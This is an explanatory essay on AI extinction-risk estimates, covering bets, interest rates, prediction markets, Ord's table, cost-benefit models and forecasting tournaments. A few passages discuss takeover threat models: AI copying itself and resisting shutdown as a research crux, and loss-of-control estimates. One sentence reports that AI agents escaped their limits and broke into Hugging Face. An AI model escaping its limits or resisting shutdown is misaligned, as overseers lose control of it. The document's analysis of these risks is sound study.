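Yudkowsky has an older bet that avoids the advance loan. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned and the world is not destroyed. The sceptic wins only if people survive, so he can collect. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he has a 1% chance of having to pay. He would also keep the $10 if nobody ever built a superintelligence, so the bet depends both on how dangerous he thinks the technology is and on whether he thinks it will arrive.

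### Interest rates as a measure of worry

If many people expected the world to end, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to cause extinction. Rates should also rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, because people who expect to be rich later have little reason to save now.

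Economists express the connection with the Ramsey rule, which, with extinction added, is roughly

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and investors come to expect the economy to grow by 30% a year instead of 2%, the rate rises by 28 percentage points. If they come to expect a 10% chance of extinction over a decade, which is about 1% a year, it rises by only about one point.

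Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the theory. Using inflation-protected government bonds, they compared real interest rates with later economic growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher rates came before faster growth. Survey forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in the next few decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

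Critics replied that investors who expect extinction have no way to profit from correcting the market. Nobody would want to own an investment that pays $100 the day after the world ends on the last day, so nobody would pay for it the day before, and so on back to the present. A worried investor can still spend more and save less, but it might take tens of millions of people doing so to move the interest rate. A commenter under Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* similarly argued that nobody will pay a financial analyst to work out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending.

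Some investors buy shares in AI companies because they expect powerful AI soon. But share prices are an even worse guide to the probability of extinction. Chow and colleagues point out that an AI boom would increase company profits while extinction would end them, and that even a boom might lower share prices by raising interest rates.

The larger problem is that interest rates cannot show whether investors are hopeful or afraid. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Pricing Transformative AI* that extinction ("doom") and the end of material scarcity ("bliss") have identical effects on asset prices, because an investor has no use for savings after either. Interest rates would be the same whether investors gave doom a 10% chance and bliss none, or bliss a 10% chance and doom none.

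Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bonds moved around major AI releases. The July 2026 version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. According to their simplest model, the average release either reduced the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points or made investors expect slightly slower growth.

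It would be odd for investors to think doom and bliss less likely each time AI advanced faster than they expected. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also calculated that the earlier version of the results implied a total fall of about three percentage points in the yearly probability of doom or bliss. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start with an implausibly high probability of at least 3% a year, or about one chance in four over a decade.

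Björkegren then added models whose developers let anyone download and modify them. Interest rates rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around those releases and fell by about the same amount around releases of closed models. Across all 47 models the net effect was roughly zero. Both kinds of model use similar technology, so a change in the expected chance of extinction probably doesn't explain these movements.

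Economists have proposed other explanations for the falls. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if most of the gains go to people who own shares, because everyone else may then expect to be poorer and want to save more in safe bonds. They say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

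Ordinary economic effects make the signal even harder to read. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) lists data-centre construction, spending by people whose AI shares have gained value, and price increases linked to AI as reasons for rates to rise. Any of these could hide a one-point change caused by fear of extinction. Low rates are decent evidence that most savers do not confidently expect AI to transform or end their lives soon, but we can't infer from them whether the market's probability of extinction is 0.1% or 5%.

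### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers often read the price as a probability. Most of the money is bet on subjects other than catastrophe. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), sports account for about 90% of trading on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections for more than 80% on Polymarket. The markets on AI extinction are mostly on Manifold, where people trade with play money.

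Many of those markets are about how AI would kill everyone or whose AI it would be. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* found that the most active one was about how it would happen, and traders' favourite answer was a gradual takeover of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had about nine traders and a closing date in 2100. Its prices, including 55% for Anthropic and 48% for OpenAI, added up to more than 350%, which would make sense only if three or four organisations typically shared the blame. Since both questions assume extinction, their prices don't measure how likely it is, and nobody could collect on a correct answer.

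A market on whether AI will kill everyone would do little better. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that traders can profit only by betting on No, so they have a reason to push the price down whatever they believe. The price may not fall to zero, because betting on No ties up money for years. If other investments pay 4% a year, a No ticket that pays $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents today, so traders might leave the Yes price at 32 cents even if they were all certain that people would survive. If the exchange paid interest on their stakes, traders who greatly feared extinction could still push the Yes price almost to zero.

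Catastrophes with survivors cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose traders give a 10% chance to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but think the exchange would have only a one-in-four chance of still paying out afterwards. A Yes ticket is worth 2.5 cents to them and a No ticket 90 cents, before interest. The market price would then imply a probability of about 2.7%, roughly a quarter of what the traders believe.

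Some markets avoid the problem by having traders bet on something else. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is a bet on whether Yudkowsky would then admit he was wrong, and the bets are cancelled if every human dies within two years of the automation. Another market on Manifold (2024) pays out according to what AI researchers say in a survey about the chance of extremely bad outcomes. Traders can collect on it, but they are forecasting the researchers' opinions, so a trader who thinks the researchers are far too relaxed should still bet on a low figure.

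### Betting on warning signs

People who disagree about AI catastrophe can bet on events that would come before it, so that winners can still use the money. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. His side breaks even if the chance of that is 20%, or somewhat more if money would be worth less to them in such a rich world.

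That bet gives a much better idea of what both sides think than the end-of-the-world bets do, but it is about growth rather than danger. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet, running to 2044, that Karnofsky wins if the world economy changes dramatically for better or worse. Like interest rates, this bet combines good and bad outcomes, and Caplan judges whether Karnofsky has won. Grilo has also bet $2,000 with the superforecaster David Manheim that US unemployment in 2027 will stay below 8%.

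Another proposal is for worried people to bet that governments will pass protective laws, such as a moratorium on new data centres. If the law passes, they win money and expect to live longer to enjoy it. But that should make them willing to pay more for the bet than the odds alone justify. If enough of them did so, the price would overstate the chance of the law passing.

How much a bet on a warning sign can settle depends on why the two sides disagree. Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, disagreed only about whether the major powers would sign a treaty, which Ana thought 80% likely and Ben 20%. They could bet on the treaty at even odds, each expecting to profit. Once they knew whether it was signed, they would also agree about the chance of catastrophe.

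Hickman and her imaginary sceptic could also bet on the cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid, since she gave it an 80% chance and the sceptic gave it 1%. But neither result would move her probability of catastrophe by even one percentage point, and the sceptic's would stay far below 1%, so they would disagree about catastrophe almost as much as before.

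## Comparing AI with other risks and setting limits on risk

Defenders of single numbers say a government needs a single probability for each danger to divide money among AI safety, pandemic defence, arms control and asteroid tracking. It must get these probabilities from somewhere other than markets, which can't price extinction. If AI is only called "serious" and asteroids "remote", a finance ministry can't work out whether AI should get twice as much money or a thousand times as much. To compare the dangers, it needs the probability of the same event, over the same period, for each of them.

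### Toby Ord's table

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. By that he means extinction, or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. These are most of his figures:

| Danger | Chance within 100 years |
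|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as permanent dictatorship or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
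| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Ord asks readers not to treat his numbers as "completely objective". He says they show the right order of magnitude, but that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a reviewer who admired the book thought even that was surprisingly confident. The reviewer also couldn't tell whether "unaligned AI" covered a dictator using an obedient AI or a slow transfer of power to machines.

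The AI figure is itself an average of the kind described earlier. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Ord got it by multiplying together a 50% chance that human-level AI is developed by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it is.

The table lets readers check priorities. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* notes that supervolcanoes are 100 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets combined, which nobody could learn from hearing that both are very unlikely. Ord's reviewer compared the table with the careers recommended by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. The charity's list included nuclear security and climate change but not the "other" human-made dangers, which Ord rates 20 times as high as either.

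However, the comparison depends on the event. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI 100 times above that from nuclear war because he thinks humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, and Shulman and Thornley assume that one would kill at least five billion people. The chance of nuclear war killing more than 10% of humanity would therefore be about 5%. If the estimate for AI stayed at 10%, it would be only twice as high.

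### When the total matters

Knowing how big a danger is does not tell a government how much good its money will do. The usual formula is

value per dollar = (reduction in probability × what is at stake) ÷ cost

The total probability of AI catastrophe affects a programme's value if the programme removes a fixed share of the risk, but not if it removes a fixed number of percentage points. A programme that removes a twentieth of the risk removes half a percentage point if the risk is 10% and a twentieth of a point if the risk is 1%, so it is worth ten times as much in the first case. A programme that removes exactly 0.1 percentage points is worth the same in both cases.

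The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of the second kind. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, is giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety and has set up an institute for other mathematicians who want to help. Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.001 times the world's population of about 8.2 billion, so he must mean 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1% relative reduction in a 10% risk would save about 820,000 lives in expectation.

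Gowers's figure of eight million is the same whether the total risk is 1% or 50%, but the total affects how believable a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is. Mathematicians would have to remove a hundredth of the risk if it is 10%, but more than a quarter if it is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated.

A safeguard helps only in cases where disaster would otherwise have happened, so the reduction in risk equals the original risk multiplied by the share of those cases in which the safeguard works. The original risk therefore matters even when a programme's supporters quote only the reduction in percentage points. The share may also fall as the original risk rises, because people who think catastrophe is almost certain usually think the problem is very hard to solve.

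Counting future generations complicates the sum. *High risk, low reward* considers a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, returns every century. If people survive this century's danger, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Removing a share f of this century's risk gives an extra f × r chance of that value, and

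f × r × v/r = f × v

The r cancels, so halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk. Removing one percentage point is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%, because at 20% humanity will probably die out soon even if it survives this century. The result changes if AI is dangerous for only a few decades and humanity is then safe for a very long time, since surviving those decades is then worth an enormous amount. The result also doesn't apply to calculations like Gowers's, which count only people alive now.

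### Does a precise figure change priorities?

A post titled *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that a rough lower limit on the probability of AI catastrophe is enough to set priorities. Its author thinks that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each have less than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, so AI should come first if its chance is above 1%. On this view, it makes little difference whether the true figure is 2% or 90%, because people should try every promising safety project quickly in either case.

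Ord would reject the first step, since he puts engineered pandemics at about 3%. On his figures, AI at 1% would come behind them.

Even if AI were the top priority, a government would still have to decide how much to leave for other risks. Elga and colleagues (2025) asked people to divide $100 million among several disasters to maximise the chance of surviving all of them. The best division depends on how likely each disaster is and how much the money would reduce its risk, and participants were told both. Suppose the only dangers are AI and a pandemic, and that they are independent. The chance of surviving both is then the product of the chances of surviving each. If the risk from AI is 10%, cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point raises overall survival by 0.9 points. If the risk from AI is 99%, the same cut raises it by only 0.01 points, because AI would almost certainly kill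 the people who survived the pandemic.

The total can also decide whether an action helps or harms. A reader who works on setting priorities made this point in the comments with the example of a race to build powerful AI. Suppose racing raises the chance of an accidental catastrophe by half, while holding back gives a hostile rival a 4% chance of winning and doing something equally terrible. If the accident risk without racing is p, racing adds 0.5 × p and removes 4 percentage points, so it is safer only if p is below 8%. Two governments that put p at 2% and 20% would make opposite choices, although both estimates are above the post's 1%.

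The same reader said they would rather have a credible figure than billions of dollars for reducing risk. Some arithmetic supports this preference. Suppose a government can fund either a programme that cuts the AI risk by a twentieth or one that cuts a 3% pandemic risk by a twentieth. It thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%.

- The pandemic programme removes 0.15 percentage points.
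- The AI programme removes 0.5 points if the risk is 10% and 0.005 if it is 0.1%, an average of about 0.25, so the government should choose it.
- If the government could find out the true risk first, it would choose the AI programme in one case and the pandemic programme in the other, removing an average of 0.325 points.

The difference is about 0.07 points, or roughly six million expected lives.

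A commenter defended the post by saying that going from 10% to 1% and from 99% to 90% "both increase the expected value of the future by 10X". That is true only of the second change, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, a factor of 1.1. But both changes add nine percentage points, or about 740 million expected lives, which still supports the idea that a given number of points is worth the same from any starting point. The two changes may not be equally easy to achieve, since the first removes nine-tenths of the danger and the second only an eleventh.

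Another commenter suggested that precision beyond the order of magnitude probably doesn't matter, and the author agreed that this was a better way to put it. This weaker claim is more plausible, but people who disagree about AI risk usually disagree about its order of magnitude.

### Economic models that use the probability

Economists have asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for the wealth that AI might bring. The answer depends mainly on risk aversion (γ in the Ramsey rule), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. With higher risk aversion, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming a hundred times richer.

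In slides, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI that speeds up growth but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a similar trade-off for AI that takes over the economy. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of extinction in each model.

| Model | Assumptions | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
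| Jones | logarithmic utility | 33% |
| Jones | risk aversion of 2 or 3 | 2% or less |
| Jones | risk aversion of 3, and AI halves death rates | 25% |
| Growiec and Prettner | logarithmic utility | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | risk aversion of 1.5 (their preferred case) | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | risk aversion of 2 | about 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner's rows assume that growth is 30% a year and that people discount the future by 3% a year. Cutting growth to 5% would lower their preferred limit only from 0.28% to about 0.11%, whereas raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 would lower it by a factor of about 40,000.

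Their preferred limit also depends on a less obvious assumption. The formula counts life as worth nothing at a bare subsistence level of consumption, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. Under the formula, people therefore already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that consumption could give them, so extra wealth from AI can add almost nothing. If subsistence were a hundredth of today's consumption, the same formula would accept a risk of about 6%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then be acceptable, but it is too high under the published assumption.

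These limits apply to the chance of extinction if people build the technology, so the comparable figure from Ord is his conditional 20%. An unconditional probability would make building AI look safer than he thinks it is.

In a separate paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much to spend on safety if people build AI anyway. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones assumes that the danger comes once, ten years from now, and that spending can remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best level of yearly spending over the decade depends on the risk:

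| Risk if nobody spends anything on safety | Best yearly spending, as a share of national output |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

In Jones's model, spending on safety becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.3%, and the best amount rises quickly after that. Whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% therefore matters a great deal, while doubling it from 1% to 2% raises the best amount by less than half. Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% along with other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Nobody has good evidence about how much safety a year's output would buy, and if the money were one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount would be zero even at a 1% risk.

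His model also requires an estimate of the risk without any safety spending. Forecasts like Hubinger's already account for the precautions people are likely to take, so using one in the model would usually understate that risk.

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They combine Ord's figures into a 17% risk of a global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. For each American, that is roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion and remove at least 0.1 percentage points of the risk. With deliberately cautious assumptions, the benefit is

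0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million Americans × $7 million per life ≈ $1.27 trillion

where 5/9 is the chance that a given person dies if a catastrophe kills five billion of nine billion people. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. The package would therefore pass the test if it removed only 0.062 points.

The 17% does not appear in that calculation, but it makes the 0.1 points believable, because they would be only about a twentieth of the decade's risk. The budget doesn't follow Ord's ranking either. AI accounts for more than half of the risk on his figures, but Shulman and Thornley allot it at most $10 billion of a detailed estimate of about $320 billion, most of which goes on pandemics. They could think of many more things to buy for pandemic defence, which is a reason to consider costs and opportunities as well as probabilities.

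### Maximum tolerable risk

A probability could also serve as a limit, so that nobody may build a system unless the chance of catastrophe is below a stated figure. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 account by the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

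The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies, before they build a superintelligent AI, to calculate the probability that people will lose control of it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, and his own estimate is above 90%.

No major AI law or company policy appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to models based on the computing power used to train them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum probability for that harm. Company policies generally require stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous abilities. Even if a numerical limit existed, a company that described its risk as "low" could not show that it had met the limit.

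Regulators in other fields set numerical limits on risk. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure by testing parts until they break and combining the failure rates, and the records of many millions of flights would show if an estimate was badly wrong. AI companies have no similar way to test for a loss of control that has never happened. They would also have a motive to find that they were under the limit, so an outside body would have to make the estimate.

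A very strict limit would require much less precise estimates than a budget does. If the limit were Compton's three in a million, the superforecasters, the AI experts and Tegmark would agree that AI exceeds it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 200. But Vasco Grilo, who bet €10,000 against extinction, put the risk below that limit, at one in ten million a year, or about one in a million over a decade. People also disagree about the limit itself. Jones's 33% is about 100,000 times Compton's three in a million, and each follows from a reasonable-sounding view of what people stand to gain.

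### Wide ranges and different kinds of evidence

One objection to all these comparisons is that the uncertainty about AI is larger than the differences between the dangers. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimated the range from past events that resemble the arrival of AI more capable than people. He looked at how many large animals died out after humans arrived, how often earlier threats and inventions proved deadly, and how often ordinary products have serious defects. Depending on how he combined them, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

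Small choices, such as how many past inventions to count, can change these figures a lot. No invention has ever caused human extinction, and one standard rule gives an event that has never happened in n attempts a probability of 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) on the next attempt. If seven past inventions looked threatening enough to count, the rule gives the next one about a 6% chance of causing extinction, compared with about 0.6% if 80 did.

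Freitas-Groff's range is narrow enough to support some comparisons with the risks in Ord's table but not others. These comparisons are rough, because the range covers a shorter period and only extinction. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war both fall inside the range, so it can't show whether AI is more dangerous than either. But even the bottom of the range is 100 times Ord's figure for asteroids.

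The kind of evidence also differs, as Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between AI and asteroids showed. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe today's AI, not the systems people are worried about.

Weak evidence also biases the ranking. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and a forecaster is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a factor of ten. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one will appear to be 1 in 100 and go to the top of the list. The danger ranked first is therefore often there partly because its probability was overestimated, and this is more likely for AI than for asteroids because the evidence about AI is weaker. Forecasters can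 correct for this by moving poorly supported estimates towards a typical value for dangers of that kind, although for AI they would first have to agree on what is typical.

A government still has to compare these dangers, because any budget already ranks them, but it can treat the figures differently. It can reasonably fix its asteroid budget for decades, since a new telescope survey is unlikely to change the estimated risk much. Its AI budget should include money for studying how large the danger is, and officials should expect to revise that budget every year or two.

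## Does the number reveal disagreement or hide it?

A government that ranks AI against other dangers has to choose whose probability to use, and informed people give figures that differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Defenders of single numbers see this spread as a reason to ask for them, because the answers quickly show who disagrees with whom. Critics reply that the answers can make a disagreement look bigger, smaller or simpler than it is.

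### One bit of information

Liron Shapira asks guests on his podcast, Doom Debates, for their p(doom). He says that more than a third of them either object to the question or give a figure far below 10%, such as 0.1%. He thinks the answer carries only about one bit of information, but that it is a "high-order bit", the one most useful for predicting what else a guest believes.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range from 10% to 90%, finding out which group a guest belongs to provides

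−(1/3) × log₂(1/3) − (2/3) × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits,

so Shapira's estimate is about right for his show. At a meeting where only one person in a hundred fell outside the range, the same question would provide about 0.08 bits. It is most useful to people who talk to both sides.

Shapira's favourite example is Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a debate about whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Tegmark supported the ban, and Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed it. More than an hour into the debate, Shapira asked both men for their probabilities of catastrophe, which he summed up as 0.1% for Ball and over 90% for Tegmark. He concluded that their policies were "totally downstream" of these numbers, and that they would propose similar policies if they both moved to something like 25% or 40%.

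The figures were less comparable than they sounded. Ball had actually said "0.01% or something like that", a tenth of Shapira's version, and he meant the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people. Tegmark meant the chance that people lose control of AI if companies can go on launching whatever they like. He added that he was "quite optimistic", because he expects China to forbid a race to superintelligence and sees growing concern among American security officials. If he thought there was a 70% chance that governments would step in, and that this would remove the danger, his unconditional probability of losing control would be about 0.3 × 90% = 27%, far below the 90% that listeners will remember.

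The numbers also explain only part of the dispute over policy. Ball said he would not worry much about the results if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He worries more about a regulator blocking useful systems over vaguer fears, such as job losses, and he thinks licensing could make tyranny more likely. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 25% could share both worries.

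Still, asking for the numbers led to one of the more revealing exchanges in the debate. Ball explained his low figure by saying that the AI companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have released it either if they had known. They disagree about whether developers will recognise the danger in time, which a listener could not have learned from either figure.

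### A shared starting point

Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a broader case for published figures in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, he says, but hardly any of them state the probability they are starting from. With a reference figure, a participant can say "I am much less concerned than these people" and explain what they got wrong. Economists have similarly surveyed professional forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and policymakers can see how expectations have changed.

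The figures are useful as a reference only if everyone is answering the same question. Karger found that earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction, so he and his colleagues spent about six months writing definitions for their 2022 tournament. The definition of an AI catastrophe alone was about three pages long.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could win money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it, these were some of the median forecasts for 2100:

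| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The last two rows give the views of specialists in AI and in nuclear weapons. In percentage points, specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. But the nuclear specialists also put the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons at more than seven times the superforecasters' figure, so the gap on AI is not unusual as a ratio. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the apparent dispute about AI may therefore be about how fragile humanity is, or about how to estimate rare events.

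The organisers' wording of questions also made a large difference to the forecasts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the tournament) reports that superforecasters put a 50% chance on "advanced AI" existing by 2060. They gave only a 13% chance to AI that could cheaply replace human labour by 2070, and 3.75% to AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by then. Quoting any one of these figures as the superforecasters' view of when powerful AI will arrive would mislead readers.

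The format of the answer can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as one in a million, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. People who think extinction is "possible but very unlikely" seem to pick a figure that sounds that way in the format they are given. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

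Few people changed their minds during the tournament. Some participants blamed the format. One had about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions that nobody would settle soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, and published figures can at least correct that mistake.

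Both groups thought that AI should be a priority for additional spending on reducing risk, although their estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of eight.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to work out why they disagreed, a method that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned side had eleven specialists, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI as a leading danger.

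Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also answered questions about earlier and later events.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
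|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about 170. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not because the sceptics had persuaded them.

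Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

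That figure is small partly because, by the law of total probability, each person's estimate already accounts for both possible answers. If both sides gave METR's finding the same probability, and that probability was right, their estimates would on average be as far apart afterwards as before. They can expect to move closer together only if they give the finding different probabilities.

The sceptics gave the finding a chance of only about 1%, and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without it, their estimate would fall only slightly, to 0.09%. A hypothetical concerned person might start at 25%, think the finding 40% likely, and move to 31% if it came and 21% if it did not. Without the finding, the gap between this person and a sceptic would shrink from about 25 percentage points to 21. With it, the gap would grow to 30 points, but the ratio of the concerned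 person's estimate to the sceptic's would fall from 250 to 31. Whether the finding would bring the two closer therefore depends on whether one compares their estimates by difference or by ratio.

Those answers date from 2023, well before AI agents escaped their limits and broke into Hugging Face, and the sceptics might give the finding a higher probability today.

The other cruxes differed by group. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, or from a war between major powers, which might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Commonly debated topics, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, would change few minds on either side.

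More of the disagreement concerned the longer term. The two sides gave almost the same probability that AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100, but the dates by which they expected it to take charge of the future were 405 years apart. Their forecasts of severe harm over 1,000 years were also close. That question covered more outcomes than the question about 2100, including the death of half of humanity and a steep fall in wellbeing, so the longer period cannot be the only reason for the agreement. But many of the sceptics still seem not to be confident that AI will turn out well. Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, had assumed that people with low figures trusted governments and engineers to make AI safe, and was surprised to learn that they mainly expected trouble to come later.

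Some sceptics objected to the label. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. These views count against Shapira's claim that policy follows from the number. The sceptics fell on one side of his dividing line, but at least some of them wanted the same urgency from governments as people on the other side did.

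### How the two sides reason

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to general views about the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, so an event as sudden as human extinction is unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans got there. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

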